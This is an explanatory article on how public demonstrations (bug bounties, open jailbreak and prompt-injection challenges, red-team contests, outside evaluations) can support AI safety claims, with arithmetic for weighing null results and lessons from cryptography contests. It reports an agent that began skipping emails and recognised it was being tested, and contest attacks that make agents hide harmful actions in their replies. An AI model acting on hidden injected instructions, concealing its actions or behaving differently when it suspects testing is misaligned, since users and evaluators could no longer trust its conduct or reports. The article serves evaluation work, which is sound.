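# Public demonstrations as evidence for AI safety claims

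## What a public demonstration is and what it can show

In AI safety, a public demonstration lets people outside the company that built an AI system watch, test or reproduce its behaviour. Developers use demonstrations to support a claim, usually that their system will not help with some dangerous task or that strangers cannot hijack it. Some publish rules and let anyone attack the system. Others pay for reports of failures, or enter the system in a contest with prize money. Outsiders also run demonstrations, often to show that a system fails where its developer said it would not.

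### The basic terms

A school might give its pupils an AI homework tutor but not want the tutor to write their essays. Any measure meant to hold the tutor to this rule is a *safeguard*. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, measures that keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and measures that keep the other safeguards working over time.

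One common safeguard is a *classifier*, a separate model that reads each request or answer, sorts it into a category (here "essay" or "not an essay") and blocks the unwanted kind. For the classifiers it built for its Claude models, Anthropic (2025) defined allowed and forbidden content in a written list of principles. Classifiers sometimes allow unwanted content and sometimes block acceptable content. Blocking a pupil who only wanted help with an outline, for example, is a *false refusal*.

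A pupil who words a request so that the tutor writes the essay anyway has found a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If the same technique also produces lab reports, book reviews and whatever else the school forbids, it is a *universal jailbreak*. A jailbreak requires a safeguard to get past, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates safety evaluations, which use the forbidden request in plain form, from jailbreak evaluations, which use a disguised version to see whether the system behaves worse. A tutor that writes essays for anyone who asks fails the safety evaluation without being jailbroken.

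NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user. *Prompt injection* here means an attack by someone else, who hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads in order to turn the agent against its user. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence, such as answering mail.) NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection and uses the bare term more widely. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter whose AI scores CVs and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the AI to approve it. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study of 200,000 real résumés, whose researchers say the practice is spreading quickly.

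*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before a real adversary does. A teacher who spends an afternoon trying to get essays out of the tutor is red teaming it. *What does AI red-teaming actually mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to Cold War military simulations in which the enemy side was red. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models on tasks such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET also warns that companies use the term for very different things, from typing prompts into a chatbot to trying to steal the model itself. Readers therefore learn little from a company's claim that it red-teamed a system unless the company also says who did what.

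### Five kinds of demonstration

How much a demonstration can show depends heavily on who controlled it. The table sets out the usual division of control.

| Kind | Who picks the system | Who sets the tasks | Who attacks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged showing | Developer | Developer | Nobody, or people the developer chose | Whatever the developer selects |
| Open challenge | Organiser, often the developer | Organiser, under published rules | Anyone who turns up | The rules, then as much of the results as the organiser releases |
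| Bug bounty | Developer | Developer, by naming the failures it will pay for | Anyone, or invited researchers | Often little, since the terms may forbid researchers to publish |
| Contest on a third party's platform | Platform and sponsors | Platform, sometimes with sponsors | The platform's members | Public rounds; private rounds stay private |
| Outside evaluator's test | Evaluator, or the developer if the model is unreleased | Evaluator | Evaluator's staff and contractors | Evaluator's findings, within the terms of access |

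Staged demonstrations provide the weakest evidence. If a developer's model refuses ten dangerous requests on stage, this shows only that it refused those ten requests, in that wording, on that day. Such a demonstration can help an audience understand what a safeguard is for, but it hardly tests the safeguard.

In an open challenge, the organiser does not control the attackers. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest with a $10,000 prize pool and 621 registrations. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level, and teams earned extra points for solving a level early or solving one that few others could. An individual can also run an open challenge. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a file of secrets, then invited readers of Hacker News, a forum popular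 with programmers, to make it leak them. The rules on the challenge's site, hackmyclaw (2026), allowed any prompt injection technique in the subject or body of an email, in any language. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) links to the full attack log and the agent's configuration, so readers can check both.

Bug bounties tend to be more closed. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak against classifiers it had not yet released. The company chose the system and the subject (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and invited the researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to the terms of such programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, the developer grades their work against a rubric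 they cannot see, and they may not publish without its consent. Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak for weapons questions secret, at least until they have fixed it, but outsiders may then never learn whether anyone succeeded. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks accepts reports from anyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement, but it does not pay.

A contest on a third party's platform puts another organisation between the developer and the attackers. The security start-up Gray Swan runs the best-known series. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October 2026 round. The choice of judges is important because sponsors have a stake in the results when their own products may be tested. AISI has helped to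 judge one Gray Swan challenge, according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

An outside evaluator has the most control over the questions. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the institute's own priorities, including whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and how they affect society, such as by manipulating beliefs. But the developer decides who sees a model before release and what happens to the findings. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, in FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to findings but dispute how serious they are and decide alone when to fix the problems.

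### Why one failure can outweigh thousands of failed attacks

"This system cannot be broken" is a claim about every possible attack. One successful attack that someone else has reproduced refutes it. No number of failed attacks can prove it, because the next one might succeed.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university that could multiply any two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, but testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the machine as a black box can therefore show that it has bugs, but never that it has none. Dijkstra proposed examining the machine's internal structure and reasoning from that. Attackers in a public demonstration mostly see only what they send and what comes back, and the possible messages to a language model far outnumber the pairs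 of 27-bit numbers.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, found the same asymmetry in computer security, with the less familiar consequence that a claim of insecurity can also be impossible to refute. If "insecure" means that somebody will break the system some day, years without a break don't rule out a later one. Herley mentions using a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Neither the critic's prediction nor the developer's claim can be tested until it includes a time limit. One alternative is to replace "secure" with stated goals that an observer can check, but a system can meet all of them and still fail if an attacker does something they don't cover.

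A single failure also refutes less than its publicity may suggest. It disproves a claim that a system never fails, but the developer may have claimed only that it rarely does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible systems on a test of 520 prompts, one giving harmful answers 1 percent of the time and the other half as often. The worse system should produce about five harmful answers and the better one two or three. If the test finds exactly one, the result favours the better system by nearly seven to one under Kaur's formula. When failures are much rarer, one harmful answer is instead evidence for the worse system. If the two possible rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the system is the worse of the two, while a test with none lowers those odds by less than 3 percent.

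### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack is still evidence. Its weight depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the system were weak, compared with how likely it was to succeed if the system were good. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of "fragile" after the test = odds before × (chance of no break if fragile ÷ chance of no break if sound)

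Here "fragile" means the attackers named in the claim can usually break the system, and "sound" means they seldom can. Suppose a judge first thinks the two are equally likely, and the test then ends in a *null result*, meaning no attack met the success criterion. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Attackers | Chance of a break if fragile | Chance of a break if sound | Belief in "fragile" after a null result |
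|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, strict scoring | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Casual visitors, strict scoring | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Experts, loose scoring | 90% | 85% | 40% |

The first row can be checked with a hypothetical set of 100 systems, 50 fragile and 50 sound. The experts break 45 of the fragile systems and 5 of the sound ones. Of the 50 systems with a null result, 5 are fragile, or 10 percent. The casual visitors break only 5 fragile systems and 1 sound one. Of the 94 systems they fail to break, 45 are fragile, or about 48 percent, so the judge knows little more than before.

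The third row shows why skilled attackers are not enough. If the scoring is so loose that even a sound system usually "fails", experts will report many breaks, and the rare cases where they find none will mean little. Kaur chose the rates in both expert rows to illustrate the arithmetic and did not measure them. The weight of a null result depends on the gap between the two rates. A high *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that work, does not guarantee a large gap.

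On these figures, it would take 26 casual groups, all failing, to shift the judge's belief as much as one expert group's failure does, and the groups would have to be independent. Visitors who all try the same well-known tricks are not independent. Kaur also counts an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, as having run only one trial. The judge's conclusion also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who thought the system 90 percent likely to be fragile would still think it 50 percent likely after the experts' null result.

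Irarrázaval's challenge is an example with real attackers. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails, and the secret did not leak. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) later gave totals of 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, still without a leak. Irarrázaval observed that most were one-shot attempts and that a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous. The agent had also begun to skip messages, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise, so it was no longer behaving as it would with an ordinary inbox. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection is working, but still advised against using such an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right, because the result is good evidence that the agent can resist casual attackers but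 only weak evidence that it could resist patient experts.

For a real demonstration, somebody has to estimate the rates in the table. The direct method is a positive control, in which the same attackers also try to break a system already known to be fragile. Laboratories often build such reference systems, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their attackers broke them. Without that figure, a reader has to judge from the circumstances of the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several that can affect red-teaming results, including who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds they have. It also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when the team had little access or money.

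### Questions for a judge

Someone who has to judge a public demonstration can take the questions in this order:

1. What exactly does the developer claim, and what result would count as a break?
2. Who attacked, what could they see, and what did they stand to gain?
3. Did anyone design attacks against this particular defence, or did they only try attacks that already existed?
4. Could somebody else run the test again and get the same result?
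5. If few attacks succeeded, or none, how far should that move belief?
6. Where a developer has tested one defence over several rounds, as Anthropic did before and after its open challenge of 2025, do the later results bear out the earlier ones?
7. If somebody reports a break, is it real, and how much harm could it do?
8. What did the announcement leave out, and who gains from the omission?
9. Which decisions can the result support, and which need other evidence?

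## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as a break

No test can refute the statement "our model is robust", because it doesn't specify which attackers the developer means, what they would have to achieve, or by when. AISI therefore advises developers to start by turning a rule from their usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such use. It also advises them to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. But this requirement still doesn't specify how much failure is too much.

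### The parts of a testable claim

The school with the homework tutor could make this claim:

> From 1 March to 30 April, no pupil with a school account and ten hours to spend will find a technique that gets version 2.1 of the tutor to write passing essays on more than 15 of 20 set titles. Over the same period, the tutor will refuse at most 1 in 100 permitted requests.

A single pupil could prove the school wrong. Each part of the claim closes off an excuse.

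| Part | In the tutor claim | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1 | The school says the break affected some other version |
| Attacker and budget | A pupil with an account and ten hours | The school dismisses any successful attacker as unrealistic |
| Harm | Passing essays | A critic counts a rude joke as a break |
| Success threshold | One technique, more than 15 of 20 titles | Either side picks the threshold after seeing the results |
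| Period | 1 March to 30 April | No result ever settles the matter |
| Cost to ordinary users | At most 1 refusal in 100 permitted requests | A tutor that refuses everything passes |

Identifying the version tested can take more than the model's name. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI test of seven models, gives the week in which each model was tested. It also gives each model's reasoning level (how much it deliberates before answering), because more deliberation generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Results can also be attributed to the wrong system. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites the company's public challenge as evidence, but acknowledges that the attackers faced earlier classifiers. The production classifiers were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to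 beat.

The attacker needs a similar description. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines its attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the project. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers would know as much, so the organisers treat the contest's success rates as an upper limit for single-attempt attacks.

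A developer can also say which harms it does not claim to prevent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* limits its claim to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It excludes non-universal jailbreaks and single facts that are already easy to find. Posting one forbidden answer online therefore does not refute the claim, though it may give people a reason to think the claim is too narrow.

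### Three thresholds compared

Even the word "universal" has no settled meaning. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, uses it for a jailbreak in which the same added text works on many different requests, possibly on unrelated subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first bounty for these classifiers, uses it for a technique that works on the vast majority of questions within one subject and yields highly detailed answers. Two developers could therefore both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak and mean different things.

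The thresholds in three large tests differ just as much.

| Test | Success on one task | What counts as a break |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty | The answer earns at least half the score of an average answer from the same model without safeguards | One report answers all ten forbidden questions |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | The answer passes three automated graders, for compliance, relevance and harmful content | One jailbreak works on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five domains |
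| Gray Swan contest | The agent carries out the hidden instruction and, in nearly all scenarios, conceals this in its final reply | Every success counts |

Much depends on what counts as a break. Suppose someone tries one jailbreak on ten forbidden questions, and a grader scores each answer by how much of the detail in the unguarded model's answer it contains.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
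|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail (%) | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 30 | 5 |

If half the detail is enough, eight of the ten answers pass. That counts as a break under a rule that requires more than 75 percent of the answers to pass, but not under one that requires all ten. If each answer must instead contain 80 percent of the detail, only four pass and the system holds under both rules. The real bounty results also depended on the threshold. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail, but none answered more than five when Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of the unguarded model. An organiser should therefore fix the threshold before the first attack and publish the scores behind the verdict, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

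Gray Swan's concealment rule also lowers the count of successful attacks. The organisers reason that users often read only an agent's final reply, so an attack that leaves no trace there is more dangerous. According to Dziemian and colleagues, roughly half the attacks that triggered the harmful action in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also met the concealment requirements, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. The rule suits a study of hidden attacks but is less suitable for a bank, because sending a customer's money to a thief does harm even if the agent reports it.

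The choice of denominator deserves as much attention as the threshold. Participants in that contest could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues state that their success rate is based on attempts.

### Do partial breaks matter?

Willison (2025), in a blog post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In the invented example, the developer can announce that nobody won even though the attacker got eight usable answers.

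Anthropic's researchers reply that building a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues put this into a simple model in which every step must succeed. A step succeeds 95 percent of the time if the attacker has an answer as detailed as the unguarded model's, and 50 percent of the time with half the detail. Taking their most successful participant as a guide, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60 percent of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

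0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

For a ten-step project, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 60 percent without safeguards to about 7 percent with them. For fifty steps, the researchers estimate that safeguards reduce it by a factor of about 100,000. They call the model illustrative, and it omits the important possibility that a real novice whose step failed could go back and ask again.

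The same arithmetic supports Willison when a project has few steps. With only one step, the safeguards lower an attacker's chance of success from 95 to 77 percent, which would hardly deter anyone. Anthropic partly agrees. It expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. An attacker might also use a different jailbreak for each question, so Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports and found that nobody got more than six fully detailed answers.

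Both sides have a case, and the right standard depends on the harm in the claim. If the harm requires a long technical project, a universal jailbreak is a reasonable target. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work with the major developers, Davies similarly distinguishes a model that produces something toxic once from a method for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information. A single success should count as a break when revealing a secret is enough to cause the harm. In either case, the organiser can address much of Willison's objection by reporting how many questions each attacker got the model to answer, and in how much detail, as Sharma and colleagues did. Anthropic's current bounty also pays on a sliding scale.

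### Counting false refusals

A system that refuses every request passes any jailbreak test. The prototype in Anthropic's bounty refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical. They then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks rather than with the people who had attacked the prototype. The bounty's result and the lower refusal rate therefore describe two different systems and should not be quoted as if they described one, because both figures have to come from the same version with the same settings.

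A developer can set the limit on refusals in advance. For the improved version, the researchers chose the settings that blocked the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits. On one public collection of long conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate.

It also matters whose requests the developer counts. Suppose one conversation in 500 is about chemistry and a classifier blocks them all. The overall refusal rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points, but chemistry students can no longer use the system for their subject. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. A fair test therefore includes harmless requests close to the forbidden subject as well as a sample of everyday traffic.

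Agents raise the same problem, since an agent that ignores all its email can't follow an instruction hidden there. Irarrázaval's agent was moving toward this when it began to skip messages during its public challenge. An organiser can check for this by mixing ordinary tasks with the attacks and reporting how many of those tasks the agent completes.

### Who grades the answers

A simple program is the most dependable grader when the claim allows one. In most Gray Swan scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a cut-off of 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that cut-off based on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

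No program can check whether a chemistry answer is dangerously helpful. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question, listed the key details in its answers, and had another model award points for each detail that a participant obtained. Participants learned to exploit this grading, and some long, rambling answers earned points through sheer volume. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They concluded that participants had found the grading weaker than the safeguards.

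A pass mark can also be stricter on some questions than on others. In Anthropic's later public challenge, the pass mark was 4 points for both a question where the unguarded model averaged 4.4 and one where it averaged 9.6. Attackers therefore needed about 91 percent of the unguarded model's average on the first question and 42 percent on the second.

Few organisers measure their graders' mistakes as openly as FAR.AI did. Its staff labelled 600 responses by hand and compared the labels with the automated verdicts. Timm and colleagues report 89 percent agreement, but the graders missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the failed attempts. The labellers were red teamers, not weapons experts, so they could judge whether an answer was specific and consistent but not whether it would work.

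These error rates can distort results in opposite directions, as two invented cases show:

- **A strong jailbreak looks weaker.** Out of 100 requests, a jailbreak works on 90. The graders catch about 69 of these and wrongly flag almost none of the other 10. The measured rate is 69 percent, so a jailbreak that works nine times in ten misses FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold.
- **A strong system looks weaker.** Out of 1,000 attacks, 10 work. The graders catch about 8 of them but also flag about 23 of the 990 failures. The measured rate is 3.1 percent, three times the true one, and most of the reported breaks are false.

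Both cases assume that the graders make mistakes at the same rate everywhere, which is not quite true. In biology they missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so if that rate were constant, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67 percent. But FAR.AI found biology jailbreaks that scored above 75 percent on one older model, presumably because the best jailbreaks produce answers that are easier to recognise. When successes are rare, a person should still check all of them and a sample of the failures.

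A claim that nobody succeeded is especially sensitive, because a single answer can decide whether it is true. In the public challenge, the automated grader sometimes refused to grade a submission. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26 percent of outcomes. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two participants who had stopped one question short of the end.

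Some verdicts depend on judgement, however good the grader is. Four entrants in that challenge got through all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that only one had used a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. That ruling may well have been right, but outsiders can't always check such decisions. The terms of Anthropic's standing bounty, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, let the company decide what counts at its "sole criteria and discretion" and keep the questions confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have an incentive to play down the severity of what researchers find. A developer that keeps its questions secret could still show them, with the disputed answers, to an independent judge.

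### From a test result to a safety case

A well-run test measures how hard a developer's safeguards are to beat. A separate *safety case* is meant to establish whether that is hard enough to release the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a UK defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

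The UK guidance on safeguards has five steps. The developer

1. states what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom;
2. lists the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gathers evidence that they work;
4. plans how to reassess them regularly, since new jailbreaks will appear;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Public demonstrations belong in the third step, where AISI wants outsiders either to produce evidence, for example through a bounty platform, or to assess evidence the developer has gathered. It also sees value in letting outsiders review the final justification.

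Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, show how the pieces could fit together for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a chosen level. Smaller claims support it, and several of them concern the test itself:

- The forbidden requests resemble what a real attacker would ask.
- The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
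- The testers are more capable than the expected attackers, have comparable resources and earn good money for succeeding.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use.

If one of these conditions isn't met, the test may make the safeguards look better than they are. Irarrázaval's agent would have failed the last condition because it had noticed that it was probably part of a security exercise.

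The developer then records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards and how many requests they get answered, scoring each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). From this it estimates the delay that a real attacker would face. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, which would take a novice 20 days without safeguards, and the test shows that evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If 50 out of 100 would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5 would persist for 60, the safeguards have stopped nine tenths of those who would otherwise have finished. Clymer and colleagues turn such estimates into a yearly figure:

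added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the guarded assistant − chance with no assistant)

For this calculation, the developer needs to know how many hours participants spent and their partial scores, because knowing only that nobody won the prize helps very little.

The estimate also goes out of date, because after release far more people will look for jailbreaks and some will share them. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing, possibly through a permanent bounty, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is heading above the limit. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. Attackers still needed time to carry out their projects, so the risk took three months to cross the limit. A response within a month was therefore soon enough.

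Those numbers come from what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious assumptions help, but too much caution produces false alarms and needless burdens for developers. The method also works only if harm happens slowly. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can act on them within days, the developer has no time to respond. The researchers leave that case to future work.

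## Choosing the attackers, their access and their reward

A bounty adds little to a safety case unless its entrants are skilled, have a good reason to try and may attack much as a real adversary would. Many computer security contests have met none of these conditions. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) described companies that offered up to a million dollars to anyone who could break their product, then treated the unclaimed prize as proof of security, which he called a fallacy.

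### Schneier's objections, applied to AI

Schneier thought most contest rules were unfair. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the secret key, and they count any weakness as a finding, even one with no practical use yet. Contest organisers, however, often handed out an encrypted file, kept the method secret and paid only for the full original text. The designers of the FEAL cipher ran such a contest in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL several times.

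This objection applies only partly to AI. Most people who would misuse a hosted chatbot can't see inside it either, so a contest that gives attackers only a chat window is fairly realistic. The same contest would be unrealistic for a model that anyone can download and modify. An organiser who pays only for a complete break also repeats the FEAL mistake, because attackers may never report lesser findings.

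Schneier also complained that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people might each spend 100 hours on a contest but all try the same things, and they might all be incompetent. An AI developer can answer this complaint better than a cipher company could. Cipher contestants worked at home on a downloaded file, whereas every message to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. The developer can therefore report how many attempts each person made and how many attempts just copied known tricks. It can't measure how long people spent thinking or practising on other models.

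The contests also offered poor incentives. A skilled analyst might earn nothing from a contest but could earn a fee or publish a paper by doing other work. Analysts doubted that little-known sponsors would judge fairly. In a comment on Schneier's *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005), a developer named Jeremy Bowers said that even a guaranteed $100 per bug would not tempt him to spend much time looking, because he could not predict what he would find or what the company would accept as a bug. AI bounties create the same uncertainty when the AI developer alone decides what counts.

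A fourth objection, from a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, is that a successful attacker may keep quiet until the product ships and then profit from the flaw. This worry is greatest when people test safeguards before release, as they did in Anthropic's bounties of 2024 and 2025. But someone who breaks a hosted model leaves a record on the developer's servers even if they don't report the break. One stated aim of Anthropic's current bounty is to test the company's own monitoring. An organiser who receives no reports of breaks should therefore search the logs for unreported ones before announcing the result.

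### SDMI and Telegram

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a group of record and technology companies that wanted to stop people copying digital music. In September 2000 it offered $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its six protection technologies. Four of them were watermarks, faint signals in a recording that a music player could detect but a listener could not. Contestants had about three weeks and a few sample files. To win, they had to remove the watermark from a song without spoiling the sound. SDMI didn't describe the method or give them a player to take apart, although a real pirate could eventually have bought a player.

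A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, announced that it had defeated all four watermarks. Schneier (2001) reports in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* that SDMI accepted only two breaks. He asks why anyone should trust the other technologies even if SDMI was right.

Winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect the money, so Felten's team gave up its claim to the prize in order to publish. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper at a workshop, the Recording Industry Association of America warned Felten by letter that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing copy protection. The team withdrew the paper. The association then said that it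 had never intended to sue. In June the researchers asked a federal court to confirm their right to publish, and in August they presented the paper at a security conference. The judge dismissed the case that November because he saw no remaining dispute to settle.

SDMI's contest showed that the watermarks were weak, but outsiders could examine the evidence only because the team turned down the prize money and took a legal risk. If every successful attacker had signed the confidentiality agreement, SDMI could have announced whatever it liked about the results.

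Telegram's contest had a different flaw, because its rules excluded most of what a capable spy would try. In December 2013 the messaging company offered $200,000 in bitcoin to the first person to read messages that two users exchanged through its encryption. Contestants could watch the encrypted traffic, but they could not alter messages in transit, pose as Telegram's server or attack either user's phone. Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the rival messaging service Signal, responded by building a deliberately terrible encryption scheme and inviting Telegram's developers to break it under their own rules. He wanted to show that even a badly broken system could survive such a contest.

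Within days of the launch, a user of a Russian programming site found a serious flaw that could have let Telegram's own server read supposedly private chats. The finding did not qualify for the prize, but Telegram paid the user $100,000 and fixed the flaw. The contest closed in March 2014 without a winner, so anyone who looked only at the official result would have missed the flaw. In response to criticism, Telegram let entrants in its second contest, which had a $300,000 prize, act as the server and tamper with traffic. Nobody won that one either. The second null result is better evidence than the first because the rules let attackers do more.

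### Why the AES competition was better evidence

Schneier made an exception for the competition that chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that now protects much of the world's data. NIST asked for candidates in 1997 and accepted fifteen the next year. Each team had to publish its full design and explain its choices. Cryptographers then spent about two years attacking the candidates and presenting their findings at open conferences. They found serious weaknesses in several. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in October 2000.

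The attackers knew every detail of the ciphers, and many of them had designed rival candidates, so they had a strong motive to find faults. They could publish anything they found, and partial results counted. Rijndael scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses its shortest key, which is 128 bits long. By the time NIST chose Rijndael, analysts had found attacks on up to seven of those rounds but none on the full cipher. NIST could therefore see how much margin remained, which an unclaimed prize for breaking all ten rounds would not have shown.

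NIST offered no prize for breaking a cipher, but Schneier's team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its candidate, Twofish. The team did not specify in advance what form the criticism had to take.

An AI developer can't copy all of this, because it replaces its models within months, while a cipher stays the same for decades. A published jailbreak for weapons questions could also help someone build a weapon. But the developer can describe its defences, reward partial breaks and let attackers start on a weakened version. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) named the defences before the contest began, so teams could study them.

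### What an unclaimed reward can show

Schneier put almost no value on an unclaimed prize, but in 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way to learn something from one. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for any working attack on its product, and nobody claims the reward within a year. Anyone who could have found an attack with $5,000 worth of effort could have made a $15,000 profit, so the *cost to break* the product, meaning the money, time and skill an attacker needs, is probably at least $20,000. If somebody does claim the reward, $20,000 is a rough upper limit instead. Schechter suggested raising the reward until someone claims it, so that the company learns the cost to break.

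The lower bound depends on several assumptions:

- Capable attackers know about the offer and have time to try.
- The rules allow the methods that a real attacker would use.
- Attackers expect the sponsor to recognise a break and pay for it.
- Nobody else will pay more for the same attack.
- Attackers can judge roughly how long the work will take and how likely they are to succeed.

A doubt about payment lowers the bound directly. An attacker who considers only money will take part when the expected payment exceeds the cost of trying. If nobody does, then

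cost to break ≥ reward × chance that the sponsor pays a successful attacker

where the cost includes the searches that fail. If attackers think a $35,000 bounty has an even chance of paying for a genuine break, its silence supports a bound of only $17,500. If a criminal would pay $20,000 for the same jailbreak, the bound disappears, because a successful attacker would do better to sell it. (These odds and the criminal's offer are invented.)

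The bound also covers only the first discovery. Once an expert has taken a month to find a jailbreak, the next person may need only a minute to copy it, so a developer can't use an unclaimed reward to estimate what misuse will cost an attacker after a jailbreak has leaked.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024, and has since raised its top reward to $25,000 and then $35,000. The models and classifiers also changed, and the bounty's terms keep successful reports secret, so an outsider can't conclude that the reward rose because nobody claimed the smaller sums, as it would in Schechter's scheme.

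Cordian argued in another reply to Schneier's essay that sponsors might not want to raise a prize very far, because a company wants to find out what existing tools can do to its product and has almost no interest in paying for research into new ways to destroy it. An organiser with that aim can still get useful evidence about known attacks, but should not present it as evidence about attacks that well-funded opponents might invent.

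### What the prizes pay per hour

Schneier estimated that a competent analyst cost at least $125 an hour in 1998. At that rate a $10,000 prize pays for

$10,000 ÷ $125 = 80 hours

or two weeks of work, which he thought too little even to read through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for 20 weeks and a $1 million prize for about four years.

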